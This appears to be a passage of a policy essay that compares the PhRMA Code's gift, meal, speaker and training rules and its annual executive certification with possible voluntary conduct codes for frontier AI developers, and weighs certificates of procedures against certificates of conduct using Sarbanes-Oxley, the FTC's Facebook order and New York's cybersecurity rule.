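# The PhRMA Code as a model for AI developer conduct codes with annual chief executive certification

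## What is the PhRMA Code, and why compare AI developers with drug companies?

The PhRMA Code is a voluntary code of conduct for drug companies in the United States. It covers their dealings with health care professionals, meaning doctors, nurses, pharmacists and anyone else who prescribes or recommends medicines. The current text, PhRMA's *Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals*, took effect on January 1, 2022. It bans most gifts and requires companies to train staff who visit doctors. A company can join a public list if it commits to the Code and its chief executive and chief compliance officer sign a statement about its procedures every year.

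AI developers also make voluntary promises, though theirs concern severe risks from their products. The comparison here is with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several US laws set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. A frontier developer typically publishes a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. On September 29, 2026, developers also signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Could the drug industry's system of annual chief executive certification and a public list hold AI companies to promises like these? Nobody seems to have published a proposal to copy the Code for AI, so the comparison has to start from the two industries' own documents.

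### The association behind the Code

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) is a trade association. It dates from 1958 and took its present name in 1994, according to the book chapter *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America* (2013), which describes its mission as advocating public policies that encourage the discovery of new medicines. PhRMA, which writes the Code and keeps the list of signatories, is therefore a lobby that answers to the companies the Code restrains.

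PhRMA is closely tied to the drug companies it represents. Richard Clark, the head of the drug maker Merck, chaired the association when it tightened the Code in 2008, according to its announcement in Pharmaceutical Online, *PhRMA Revised Marketing Code Reinforces Commitment To Responsible Interactions With Healthcare Professionals* (2008). In 2026 the chair of the board is Rob Davis, also the head of Merck, according to pharmaphorum's *PhRMA hires ex-House Majority Leader Eric Cantor as its CEO* (2026). Cantor, a former Republican leader in the House of Representatives, was due to become chief executive on November 9, 2026, with drug pricing as the top issue.

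PhRMA membership depends on research spending. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *PhRMA tightens membership criteria* reported that companies must spend at least $200 million a year and at least 10% of sales on research and development, both averaged over three years. Several well-known but smaller companies no longer qualified under these thresholds, which don't measure how a company treats doctors.

### The prescriber problem

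In most markets the same person chooses, pays for and uses a product, but with prescription drugs the doctor chooses, the patient takes the drug, and an insurer or the government usually pays most of the bill. Licks Legal's *PHRMA updates its code on interactions with health professionals* calls the business singular because physicians, not manufacturers, prescribe the product, and describes the challenge as setting limits that keep marketing from intruding on the doctor-patient relationship.

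Drug companies have an obvious reason to interfere in a doctor's choice of drug. The doctor neither pays for the drug nor suffers its side effects, and a doctor who changes habits may prescribe a company's drug for years. A dinner or a speaking fee costs little compared with those sales. The patient has no practical way to tell whether the dinner affected the prescription.

Much of this contact runs through company representatives, the employees or agents who visit health care professionals to present a company's drugs. The Code describes them as often the main point of contact between the companies and the people who prescribe. They bring lunch and information on dosing, interactions with other drugs and new safety findings. PhRMA argued in 2008 that the companies that develop medicines know them best and are in the best position to inform doctors about them. It is hard to dispute that the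 companies know their medicines best, but more doubtful that they are best placed to inform doctors, since the company that knows most about a drug also has the most to gain from a flattering account of it. Still, PhRMA's argument explains why the Code regulates the visits and does not try to end them, since a ban would stop the information along with the selling.

Under PhRMA's principle, only the patient's medical needs and the doctor's knowledge and experience should guide treatment, and care should also be "perceived as being based" on those things alone. The Code's stated reason for objecting to gifts such as mugs is that they may give people the wrong idea about what the representative is there to do, even though hardly anyone believes that a doctor prescribes a heart drug in return for a mug.

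Federal prosecutors are less concerned with appearances than with how kickbacks affect treatment. Porzio's *Pharma & Medtech Symposium* (2026), a set of slides from a law firm's conference, reproduces Justice Department language on kickback schemes that let drug manufacturers "insert themselves into the doctor-patient relationship" and so may undermine the objectivity of treatment decisions. The department says it aims to protect federal health programs, which pay for care, as well as the patients in them.

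### How the Code grew

The first version took effect on July 1, 2002. JD Supra, a legal news site, treats that as the Code's first publication, but the industry already had a national code, which the 2002 text substantially updated, according to *Ethical pharmaceutical promotion and communications worldwide*. PhRMA (2002) called the Code voluntary and "strongly encouraged" each member company to adopt procedures to assure adherence to it, although the same article says the update required members to follow its guidelines. There was no certificate and no public list. Representatives could still hand out pens and notepads with a drug's name on them, and occasionally a stethoscope.

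PhRMA announced the revision that gave the Code its current form on July 10, 2008, to take effect in January 2009. U.S. Pharmacist's *Drug Marketing to Change* (2008) reports that the members accepted it unanimously and that it was not the industry's first attempt to police itself. The revision prohibited giveaways of pens and mugs, as well as restaurant meals with sales representatives, and introduced the executives' certification and the public list. The text of that version, PhRMA's *Code on Interactions with Healthcare Professionals*, was also addressed to all companies that interact with health care professionals about drugs, and no longer only to members.

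Billy Tauzin, then PhRMA's president, acknowledged that the industry had heard calls to do better from policymakers, health care professionals and others. The Pharmaceutical Online text adds that PhRMA had recently accepted a revised version of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, then a bill in the Senate. It links both this decision and the code to the value of transparency in companies' relationships with doctors.

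A 2019 revision changed little. According to JD Supra, it covered the same topics as the 2009 version and was consistent with the code of the industry's international federation, which sets minimum standards for its members worldwide.

The next revision had a more obvious cause, a special alert about speaker programs issued in November 2020 by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (OIG), which polices fraud in federal health programs. In a speaker program, a company pays one health care professional to talk to others about its drug. Epstein Becker Green's *Revisions to the PhRMA Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals* summarizes the OIG's complaints: companies often chose speakers for the business they brought in, the venues were expensive and served alcohol, and at some events the audience learned little or nothing. PhRMA released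 its revision on August 6, 2021. Most of the changes concern speaker programs and follow the alert closely.

The 2002 and 2009 versions of the Code called for companies to have procedures "to assure adherence" to it, while the current version calls for procedures that "foster compliance". The change may only make the wording consistent, since the 2009 certificate already used the word "foster". But it weakens the general duty to match what executives sign, because a company can foster compliance without achieving it.

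PhRMA appears not to have revised the Code since January 2022. Bayer's *California Compliance Information* cites the Code as effective January 2009 and revised January 2022. ViiV Healthcare's *Annual Declaration for Purposes of California Health & Safety Code*, dated July 1, 2026, still refers to the Code as a standard that California law requires companies to have policies for.

### Signing up, and what kind of rule this is

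A company does not have to belong to PhRMA to sign the Code. Both Epstein Becker Green and Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021) describe the signatories as a mix of members and non-members, so a firm whose research budget is too small for membership can still sign.

A certificate is a statement signed by named executives. Under the Code, they state that the company has policies and procedures in place to foster compliance. The certificate does not cover what representatives actually did in the past year. PhRMA patterned the idea on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that requires executives of public companies to certify their financial reports. External verification is a check by an outside party that the procedures exist. The Code encourages but does not require this check at least every three years. Merck's *Statement on PhRMA Revised Marketing Code* (2024) reports that the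 company completes the certificate every year and the outside check every three years.

All of this is self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, an article about Canada, gives two theoretical reasons to prefer self-regulation to government regulation. First, it costs the government less, and agencies rarely have the resources to deter companies from cheating anyway. Second, the industry has more current knowledge of its own practices than any regulator.

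The article's objection is that an industry code may curb the excesses of individual firms but leave alone the practices that profit them all. Suppose a code lets companies describe the uses of a statin, a cholesterol drug, more broadly than the approved product information does. Every statin maker may benefit, and none has much reason to complain about the others. This seems a more serious worry than cheating, because a company can follow such a code fully and leave the public no better off.

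The Code also has little power to punish violations. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* mentions it as an example of a code without significant sanctions. Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says that codes of this type have no legal authority, but that companies adopt this one because OIG endorsed it in 2003 and some states have made it mandatory.

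### The case for the comparison

Frontier AI has some of the features that shaped the drug industry's code. A few large companies do most of the important work, so readers of a public list of participating companies can notice who is missing. Nobody would notice a missing company in an industry of ten thousand small firms.

The companies also know things that outsiders do not. A drug maker has its trial data and years of experience with the molecule. An AI developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what went wrong, while most outsiders see only the finished product. This inside knowledge is the usual argument for letting an industry write its own rules, but it also makes those rules hard to trust. According to the article on Canadian complaints, the British drug industry's association and the separate body that administers its code have both said that the integrity of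 self-regulation depends on the assumption that companies can be relied on for complete and accurate information. An AI code would need the same assumption, though many people want such a code because they doubt that assumption.

The code's revisions have also followed outside pressure, with the 2009 revision coming after criticism from policymakers and the 2022 revision after a fraud alert. This could mean that pressure works and that a voluntary code can respond to it faster than a statute or, less generously, that the industry gives up about as much as it must to avoid stricter law. The dates fit both readings, and voluntary promises from AI developers can be read in the same two ways.

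Yearly certification has also been adopted in new fields before. PhRMA borrowed it from financial reporting and applied it to gifts for doctors, such as lunches and pens. It later applied the same certification to its separate principles on advertising drugs to consumers, as it announced ahead of a change that took effect in April 2019, and all of its members at the time signed up. Certification can therefore be used for more than gifts to doctors, although all of these fields already had a good deal of law.

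### Where the two industries part

The Code covers marketing, as its preamble says, and leaves relationships with clinical researchers to a separate set of PhRMA principles. Before a company's representatives promote a drug to doctors, an outside regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has already decided that the drug is safe and effective enough to sell. The Chambers guide explains that federal law prohibits putting a drug into interstate commerce for a use that the FDA has not approved.

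AI safety commitments cover the earlier stage: how a company builds a model, which dangers it tests for, and when it releases or withholds the model. A drug company could break every rule in the Code and still be selling a good medicine, though some patients taking it would have done better on another one. But if an AI developer ignores its safety framework, the product itself may be dangerous.

AI products usually have no equivalent of the prescribing doctor either. Someone who opens a chatbot has probably picked it without consulting a professional, or uses it because an employer bought it. A few people have a role something like the doctor's, such as the official who selects a model for a government agency or the outside evaluator whose report customers rely on. A rule against developers buying these people dinner might be worth having, but it would not address most of what worries people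 about frontier AI.

This rules out copying the Code's contents wholesale. The signature, the public list and the outside check could in principle be attached to rules about anything, but the subject of the rules affects how easily an executive can certify compliance. A chief executive can find out with fair confidence whether the company has banned gifts such as mugs and trained its representatives. But competent people disagree about whether a new model has been adequately tested for dangerous abilities, so two honest executives with the same test results might not both be willing to sign.

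## What may a drug company give a doctor, and how must its representatives be trained?

The Code allows a drug company to give a doctor a plastic model of a knee for the examination room, but not a mug. The company may pay the doctor to speak to colleagues about its drug, but may not take the doctor out for golf. Some of these rules are easy to apply. Others depend on judgments about what is "modest" or "reasonable", and a chief executive who certifies the company's procedures must also certify its procedures for making those judgments.

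### Gifts

The ban on entertainment is the strictest rule. Companies should not offer theater or sports tickets, sporting equipment or vacation trips to any health care professional who is not their own salaried employee. In PhRMA's current text, the ban applies regardless of the item's value, even if the doctor works for the company as a speaker or consultant or the entertainment is secondary to an educational purpose.

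The 2002 version had an exception for doctors who were working for the company. In one of PhRMA's worked examples from that year, 300 doctors spend two days at a golf resort training as speakers, with a few hours of golf, and PhRMA answers that this "appears to comply". For the 2009 version, PhRMA added lobster and filet mignon to the example, perhaps to make the problem more obvious, and changed the answer to no.

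The Code separately bans items that don't educate anyone, such as pens, note pads, clipboards and mugs, with or without a logo, even if they come with an educational brochure. It bans flowers and artwork because they benefit the doctor personally. It also bans cash and equivalents such as gift certificates, except as pay for genuine services. The Code doesn't directly apply to receptionists and office managers, but PhRMA tells companies to follow it with them too, since dealings with a doctor's staff would be hard to separate from dealings with the doctor. Companies may still leave free drug samples for patients.

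Companies may also occasionally give items designed primarily to educate patients or professionals, if each is worth $100 or less and has no value to the recipient outside work. A medical textbook or a journal subscription qualifies, but a laptop that the doctor could teach with doesn't, because the doctor could also use it at home. PhRMA has updated its example of a forbidden device from a VCR in 2002 to a DVD player in 2009 and now a laptop. But it has kept the $100 limit since 2002, so inflation has made the rule stricter.

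### Meals

Company representatives may offer an occasional meal with an informational presentation. The meal must be "modest as judged by local standards", separate from any entertainment, and in a setting where people can have a proper conversation. When the host is a field sales representative or that person's immediate manager, the meal must also take place in the doctor's office or hospital. Spouses and other guests can't join, even if the doctor pays for them, unless they are health care professionals for whom the presentation is suitable.

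Since 2022 the company must also have reason to expect that everyone who eats will have a substantive discussion with the representative, and must take reasonable steps to confirm it, so "grab-and-go" meals are not allowed.

The location rule depends on the host's job. A senior executive may take a doctor to a restaurant if the meal is modest and the conversation is substantive. PhRMA presumably worries more about sales staff, though a doctor may feel just as grateful for a good dinner with an executive.

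The Code puts no dollar figure on "modest". *Quantifying Industry Spending on Promotional Events Using Open Payments Data* (Grundy, Held and colleagues, 2024) estimates what companies spend, using the federal database in which drug and device makers report their payments to health professionals. It counts three or more meal payments as one event if the company, product, state, date and amount all match. For 2022 it found about 1.15 million such events. About 80% cost between $10 and $30 a head, but 8,653 cost $150 or more. These figures include device makers and companies that never signed the Code, so they can't show how often signatories broke it. Because the Code sets no limit, a signatory that hosted a $150-a-head dinner might also argue that the price was modest for Manhattan.

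### Paid speakers and consultants

A company may hire doctors as advisers or speakers. It should choose them for their expertise and pay them fair market value, roughly what a buyer with no interest in their prescriptions would pay for the work. The 2022 version added an explicit rule that companies should not base the choice or the pay on business the doctor has generated or might generate.

The Code lists signs that a consulting arrangement is genuine. The company should have a written contract and should have identified a need for the advice before approaching anyone. It should hire no more advisers than the work requires, keep records and use their advice. PhRMA's president called the first version of the guidelines "crystal clear", but Psychiatric News' *Drug Industry Responds to Complaints About Marketing* (2002) said readers might reasonably differ over the consultant rules.

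Companies often know what each doctor prescribes, so nobody can easily check whether they chose a speaker for that reason. The Code lets them use prescriber data, which identifies the doctor but not the patients, to focus their marketing. If a drug's heaviest prescriber becomes a paid speaker, the company can say it wanted someone with experience of the drug, which may be true. In the current version of the golf resort example, the company picks speakers partly on its district managers' recommendations, and PhRMA does not object to that part. The OIG is stricter and regards any influence by sales or marketing staff over the choice of speakers as suspect, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *PhRMA Code Revisions to Go Into Effect January 2022*.

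Each company should also cap what it pays any one doctor for speaking in a year. It must set the cap "individually and independently", presumably because competitors who agreed on a common limit would risk violating antitrust law. One signatory could therefore choose $20,000 and another $200,000, and both would comply. An auditor can confirm that a company set a cap and stayed under it, but has no basis in the Code for calling the cap too high.

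Most of the rules for running speaker programs date from 2022. Companies should not pay for or provide alcohol, and when they serve a meal, they should invite only people with a genuine educational need for the talk. It is generally inappropriate to attend the same talk twice or to attend a talk one has already given. McDermott Will & Emery point out that PhRMA went further than the OIG on alcohol, which the OIG's 2020 alert had only called suspect, but not as far on restaurants. The OIG was wary of restaurants in general, while the Code excludes only "high-end" ones.

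PhRMA also loosened one rule in the same revision. The 2009 text called all resorts inappropriate for consultant meetings and speaker training, but the current text refers to "luxury resorts" and recreational venues. Companies may now have to judge whether a resort counts as luxurious.

### Training

The 2002 version covered the training of paid speakers but not of a company's sales force. Since 2009, the code has called for companies to train everyone who visits health care professionals on their behalf, including outside agents. The training should cover the relevant laws and industry codes, general science, and enough about the company's products to give accurate information consistent with FDA requirements. Science belongs in the training because a representative who misstates a dose can harm a patient, even when no gift is involved.

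Companies should repeat or extend the training "as needed", periodically assess whether representatives comply with company policies and standards of conduct, and take "appropriate action" when they don't. The Code sets no hours, exam, pass mark or timetable, and "appropriate action" could mean anything from a conversation with a manager to dismissal.

Read literally, the assessment rule would require a company to check what its representatives do, for instance by sending managers along on visits or reviewing expense reports. A quiz on the rules would not be enough. Merck reports that its compliance program already requires periodic assessments of this kind, in addition to the Code. Company spokespeople told Psychiatric News in 2002 that their internal policies were at least as strict as the new guidelines. The Code may therefore have changed less at some large companies than its text suggests.

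### Four cases from the Code

The Code ends with 25 questions and answers, many of which describe situations at imaginary companies. Four of the 25 show how much the rules differ in what they require of the person applying them.

In one example, a sales representative brings pizza to a medical office at lunchtime. This is acceptable if the representative gives a presentation, the meal is modest and occasional, and the company takes reasonable steps to confirm that each person who eats has a substantive discussion. Dropping off the pizza and leaving is not acceptable. A spokesman quoted in Healthcare News described the usual format as a session of 35 to 45 minutes over pizza or sandwiches, with everyone at the clinic asking questions. But a receptionist might take a slice, listen for five minutes and go back to the phones. An auditor could see from the records what the pizza cost and who signed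 for it, but not whether the receptionist had a substantive discussion.

The bookstore case needs much less judgment, because receipts are enough to decide it and nobody has to assess the quality of the representative's talk. A representative invites doctors to a bookstore café, gives a talk on a new drug over lunch, and hands each of them a $30 gift certificate for books. The lunch breaks the Code because it is outside the office or hospital, and the certificate breaks it because a general gift certificate counts as cash. A certificate good only for a medical textbook would have been allowed. In the 2002 version, the representative served coffee and cake, and only the certificate broke the Code.

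In one of PhRMA's examples, a company representative wants to take a doctor for a round of golf and lunch. This has not been allowed since 2002, even if the two together cost only $65 and the doctor is too busy to see easily in the office. Grom (2002) wrote in *Heal Thyself* that the new rules on golf and tickets left "less room for interpretation".

The stethoscope is the only one of the four for which the overall answer has changed. In 2002 a company could occasionally give one, because it primarily benefited patients. Since 2009 it can't, because a stethoscope is used to treat patients, not to educate anyone. The distinction is a little artificial, since a stethoscope may well do patients more good than a plastic model of a knee. But PhRMA has already classified these items, so a representative only has to remember the classification.

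Most parts of the Code mix facts that anyone with the records can check and standards that someone has to interpret:

| Subject | What records can settle | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | No golf, tickets, pens, mugs or gift certificates | Whether an item is mainly educational, and how often is "occasional" |
| Meals | In the office or hospital when a sales representative hosts | Whether the meal was modest and the discussion substantive |
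| Speaker programs | No alcohol at the company's expense; a company representative present | Whether guests needed the education, and whether the restaurant was high-end |
| Speaking and consulting pay | A written contract for consultants; an annual cap for speakers | Whether the pay was fair and the need legitimate |
| Training | Each representative received it | Whether the representative knows enough, and which discipline is appropriate |

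### Why a ban is easier to enforce than a limit

The Code's flat ban on golf is easier to enforce than a spending limit would be, because one golf course receipt with a doctor's name on it is enough to show a violation. If the Code had instead allowed golf up to $75 a person, the representative would need to know the green fee, whether the cart counts, and how to divide the lunch bill. A dishonest representative could lower the price per person by listing a guest who never came. The company would also have to decide whether two $40 rounds broke the limit, and whether to include what another representative had already spent on the same doctor.

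The federal payment database shows how much work a value limit creates. According to *Data Collection*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs the database, companies must report individual payments above $13.82 for 2026. They don't have to report smaller payments unless the doctor's total for the year passes $138.13, when they must report them all. So a company can't tell whether it has to report a $12 sandwich until it has added up everything else the doctor received that year. Large companies have software for this, but a representative buying lunch can't work out the total on the spot.

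A ban also makes training simpler than a spending limit does. Representatives can learn "no golf" in a few seconds, and they can repeat it without seeming stingy when a doctor asks for a game. A limit is easy to treat as an allowance, particularly if a competitor is spending right up to it. If every signatory stops giving out mugs at the same time, none of them has to worry that its rivals still do.

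Enforcing the ban still depends on honest records. An auditor who reads only expense reports will miss a representative who pays for the golf personally or records it as a business lunch. The ban is also broad enough to cover harmless gifts, such as the stethoscope. PhRMA seems to have decided that losing a few useful gifts was acceptable if it avoided having to argue about each one.

### What the bans leave open

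The 2008 revision of the PhRMA Code banned pens and mugs, which were the easiest things to ban. Daniel Carlat, a psychiatrist and former paid speaker for a drug company, told American Medical News (2008) that the revision was "completely cosmetic", and that critics of the industry had never focused on pens and mugs. U.S. Pharmacist likewise wrote that it left "plenty of wiggle room" for promoting drugs. Carlat was right to look past pens and mugs, because companies spend more on other things. But "completely" seems too strong, since the revision also ended golf for paid speakers and restaurant meals hosted by sales representatives.

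Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type*, found that drug and device companies paid American doctors $12.13 billion between August 2013 and the end of 2022, excluding research money and royalties. The median doctor received $48 over the whole period, the price of a few lunches, while the top 0.1% received an average of almost $2 million each, far more than meals could account for.

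*Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* examined payments to doctors on the panels that write widely used cancer treatment guidelines. Meals were the most common payments, but speaking and consulting fees were worth the most. In 2016, one panelist received $561,856 in the kinds of payment that the network limits.

Industry payments are divided differently for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also prescribe. *Evaluation of Industry Payments to US Advanced Practice Clinicians in 2021* reports that they received $121 million that year. The rules on meals cover more than half of that money, since $69 million was food and drink. Another $32 million was for services other than consulting, a category that includes speaking, and $8 million was for consulting.

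The Code allows all of these fees if the work is genuine and the pay is fair. For doctors who sit on guideline panels, or on the committees that decide which drugs an insurer or hospital will cover, the main extra safeguard is disclosure. A company that hires such a doctor as a speaker or consultant should require the doctor to disclose the relationship to the panel or committee, and to keep doing so for at least two years after it ends. The panel or committee then follows its own procedures to decide whether the doctor must sit out decisions about the company's drug.

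## What do the chief executive and compliance officer sign, and do such signatures change conduct?

Each year, the chief executive and the chief compliance officer certify that their company has adopted policies and procedures to "foster compliance" with the Code, not that it complies. Section 15 of the Code sets out the whole arrangement in less than a page.

### Section 15, clause by clause

Section 15 opens by advising the whole industry to adopt such procedures, which a company can do without telling anyone.

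To get onto the public list, a company must also announce publicly that it will abide by the Code and complete the annual certificate. PhRMA then names the company on its website, with contact details for the chief compliance officer and, "at the appropriate time", the status of the certificate. The announcement covers much more than the certificate because it commits the company to the rules themselves. But it concerns future conduct, and the Code doesn't require any named person to sign it, whereas the chief executive and chief compliance officer both sign the certificate.

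It is easy to confuse certifying that a company has processes for complying with certifying that it complies. In a 2008 press release carried by Pharmaceutical Online, PhRMA said executives would certify that they "have processes in place to comply", then a few lines later called the results "annual certifications of compliance". Someone who looks up a company on the list of certifying companies could easily think its executives had certified that it complies.

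The certificate's wording also requires little of the procedures. A company with a written meals policy, a training course and someone to answer questions can reasonably claim to have procedures in place that foster compliance. The officers don't certify that the procedures work or that anyone has tested them. The certificate would be false if the company had no procedures, or perhaps if its procedures were so obviously for show that nobody could believe they fostered compliance.

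If a doctor or competitor complains to PhRMA about a company's conduct, PhRMA refers the complaint to that company's chief compliance officer, one of the two people who signed the certificate. Section 15 doesn't provide for PhRMA to investigate the complaint, publish it or ask how it was resolved. The referral still has some value, because the officer can get the expense reports faster than a trade association could and can't later claim not to have heard about the complaint. But if the officer does nothing, the complainant has no further recourse under the Code.

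PhRMA has prepared general guidance for the optional external verification and says it will list on its website the companies that have obtained one. The outside party checks only what the executives certify, so verification protects the public against a company that falsely claims to have a training program, which is probably the false claim a large drug company is least likely to make. Section 15 itself sets no qualifications for the verifier and no test of independence.

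Section 15 doesn't set any penalty, such as a fine or suspension, or any procedure for taking a company off the list. A company that stops certifying presumably disappears from the list or is listed without a current certificate. But nothing in section 15 prevents a company from staying on the list if it certifies every January and breaks the meal rule every week.

### Forty bad lunches

Suppose a company's representatives make 10,000 lunch visits in a year. The company has trained all of them and has a written policy on meals. Its compliance staff audit a random sample of visits and discipline anyone they catch breaking the rules. Still, on 40 visits the representative leaves sandwiches at the front desk and drives off, which the Code forbids.

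The chief executive's certificate is true because the company has procedures and they plausibly foster compliance, since 99.6% of the lunches followed the rule. The certificate would be just as true if 400 lunches had broken the rule, and no number would clearly make it false. If 4,000 had, a critic could argue that the procedures weren't fostering much compliance, but the company could answer that there would have been 6,000 without them.

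A certificate of conduct is hard to word. If it says "the company complied with the Code this year", a single lunch that breaks the Code makes it false, so hardly any honest executive of a large company could sign it. The executive can probably sign "complied in all material respects", but must then decide whether, say, 40 improper lunches are material, and the public never learns about them.

Another option is to limit the statement to what the executive knows: "I am not aware of any violation that the company has not corrected." This seems fair to the person signing, but it favors companies that check less, unless the executive must also state how thoroughly the company checked. If the company audits 500 of the 10,000 visits, it should expect to find two of the 40 bad ones, and it has about a 13% chance of finding none. If it audits only 100, the chance of finding none rises to about 67%.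 If it audits no visits, it will find no violations, and the chief executive can honestly sign.

So a useful certificate of conduct would need to include the audit results. It might read: "We audited 500 visits chosen at random. Two broke the meal rule, and we disciplined both representatives. We estimate that between 5 and 140 of the year's 10,000 visits broke it." That range is a 95% confidence interval. It is wide because the audit found only two violations, and a company that wanted a narrower range would have to audit more visits.

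It is easy to see why a trade association chose something else, since a company that published these figures would look worse than a competitor that had barely checked. A more respectable reason is that a chief executive controls whether the company trains its staff, but not what each representative does. Certifying procedures holds executives to what they can control, but the public mostly cares about how representatives behave.

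### What PhRMA took from Sarbanes-Oxley, and what it left

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires much more than the certificate that PhRMA modeled on it. Under the Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer both sign two certificates, one under section 302 and one under section 906.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets. According to Faegre Drinker's *CEOs and CFOs Required to Certify SEC Reports*, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing whose absence would make it misleading. They also certify that the financial information fairly presents the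 company's financial state.

The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* also requires the officers to accept responsibility for establishing and maintaining the company's controls behind its reported numbers. They must certify that they have evaluated how well the controls work, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls.

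Section 906, a criminal law, requires the two officers to submit a separate written statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. They must certify that the report fully complies with the securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, an officer who certifies a report while knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

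Under Sarbanes-Oxley, executives vouch for both the truthfulness of a report and the controls meant to ensure it. PhRMA's certification covers only the controls, and signatories don't have to evaluate them or disclose weaknesses to anyone. If the SEC had adopted PhRMA's version, executives would certify that the company had accounting procedures without certifying that its accounts were right.

PhRMA does have a defense for not requiring a statement about results. A chief executive can read a financial report before signing it, and an auditor has already examined it, but nobody can check ten thousand lunches. This seems to justify a softer statement, with words like "based on my knowledge", more than it justifies having none.

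The two systems also differ in what happens when an executive won't sign. Faegre Drinker's note observed that the Act neither explicitly allows an officer to decline nor sets out criminal penalties for declining, but it predicted significant market consequences. Investors would want to know why a chief financial officer had refused, but it is less clear that anyone would ask why a drug company's entry on PhRMA's website had lapsed.

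### Mark Zuckerberg's certificates

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Facebook (now Meta) over users' privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its designated compliance officers also had to start signing certificates.

The FTC (2019) order requires Facebook's chief executive and compliance officer to sign one certificate every quarter and another every year. In the quarterly certificate, they certify that Facebook has "established, implemented, and maintained" a privacy program that complies with the order in all material respects, and that the company isn't aware of any material noncompliance that it has not corrected or disclosed to the FTC. In the annual certificate, they certify the same things about the whole order.

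Facebook's certificate, much like PhRMA's, is about a program, but the FTC specified what Facebook's program must include. Facebook must assess its privacy risks at least once a year, train all employees annually, review every new or modified product for privacy before launching it, and record the safeguards it considered and rejected, with reasons. An executive who certifies that all this happened is certifying quite a lot of conduct. The line between certifying procedures and certifying conduct therefore depends partly on who wrote the procedures, because a company that writes its own can always choose ones it already follows.

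The order also addresses the risk that a company won't look for problems in its own program. An independent assessor must review the program's first 180 days, then review it every two years for 20 years. The assessor must judge whether the program is effective, identify gaps, and explain why the evidence is sufficient, and no finding may rely primarily on the word of Facebook's management. Facebook picks the assessor, but the FTC and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice. Under the PhRMA Code, external verification is optional, and the verifier need only confirm that the procedures exist.

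Facebook's compliance officers have some protection from Zuckerberg, who signs alongside them. The FTC announced that only the independent directors' committee can remove them, not Zuckerberg or any Facebook employee. The PhRMA Code has no comparable rule, so a drug company's compliance officer may have to tell the chief executive that the certificate isn't safe to sign while depending on the chief executive for a job.

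The FTC also announced that any false certification would expose the signers to individual civil and criminal penalties. James Kohm, one of its enforcement officials, told WGBH (2019), "There's no way that the CEO can bury his head in the sand." But two FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it did too little to fix the underlying problems or deter new ones.

The FTC's order also requires outside developers whose apps use Facebook data to certify every year that they comply with Facebook's terms, and Facebook must cut off those that don't certify. Facebook must also monitor the developers through manual reviews, automated scans and tests at least once a year. The FTC evidently thought that some developers would sign and still break the terms.

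### Forms that allow for failure, and letters about payments

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500.17, sets out what executives should file if their company did not comply, which the other certificates do not address. By April 15, a bank, insurer or other covered firm must file with the state's Department of Financial Services either a certification that it materially complied with the rule during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. The acknowledgment must list the sections the firm failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that the firm already has.

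The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer sign whichever document the firm files. A certificate must be based on enough data and documentation to demonstrate compliance, and the firm must keep those records for five years in case the department asks for them. The department added the acknowledgment in late 2023. Before that, the rule offered only the certificate, so a firm with a known gap had to either file a false certificate or miss the deadline.

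The department has punished false certificates as well as bad security. In 2022 the cruise company Carnival, which held New York insurance licenses, agreed to pay the department $5 million after a series of data breaches. The department found, among other things, that Carnival had improperly certified compliance for three years in a row.

In the example of the 40 lunches, a form like New York's would let the drug company name the meal rule, say how many violations it found and describe what it changed. The executive wouldn't have to stretch the meaning of "material". But admitting a failure to a regulator is easier than admitting it on a public website, and PhRMA's system has only the website. If a public list labeled companies "complied" or "did not comply", most would probably find a way to be listed as "complied".

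The European drug industry has its own, narrower yearly certificate. The code of its federation, EFPIA, requires companies to disclose what they pay to health professionals, health care organizations and patient groups, and a senior executive signs a letter about those disclosures. In its *EFPIA Code Disclosure 2025 Self-Certification Scheme* (2025), Amgen certifies that it made its disclosures in every country where it operates and the code applies, that they include indirect payments, and that it collected the data as the code requires. The letter excludes countries where the law already requires disclosure. Other companies, including AstraZeneca and Bristol-Myers Squibb, used almost identical wording.

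The letter mostly states what the company did. A journalist who found an undisclosed consulting fee paid to a German cardiologist could show that the letter was wrong, whereas finding an improper lunch would not show that a PhRMA certificate was wrong. But the letter covers only disclosure, so a company could pay the cardiologist far too much, publish the figure, and still sign truthfully.

The letters also have only one signature and specify no penalty. Companies differ in who signs. BIAL, a Portuguese company, had its chief executive sign for 2025, and Boehringer Ingelheim had the chairman of its board of managing directors sign. At Astellas the signer was the president for established markets, and at Bristol-Myers Squibb it was a senior vice president for Europe. A regional head may well know more about European payments than the chief executive does, but the company risks less embarrassment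 if that person is wrong.

| Certificate | Who signs | What they vouch for | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhRMA Code | Chief executive and chief compliance officer | Procedures to foster compliance exist | PhRMA, which publishes the status | None named |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report is true to their knowledge, and they have evaluated the controls | SEC and investors | Civil action by the SEC |
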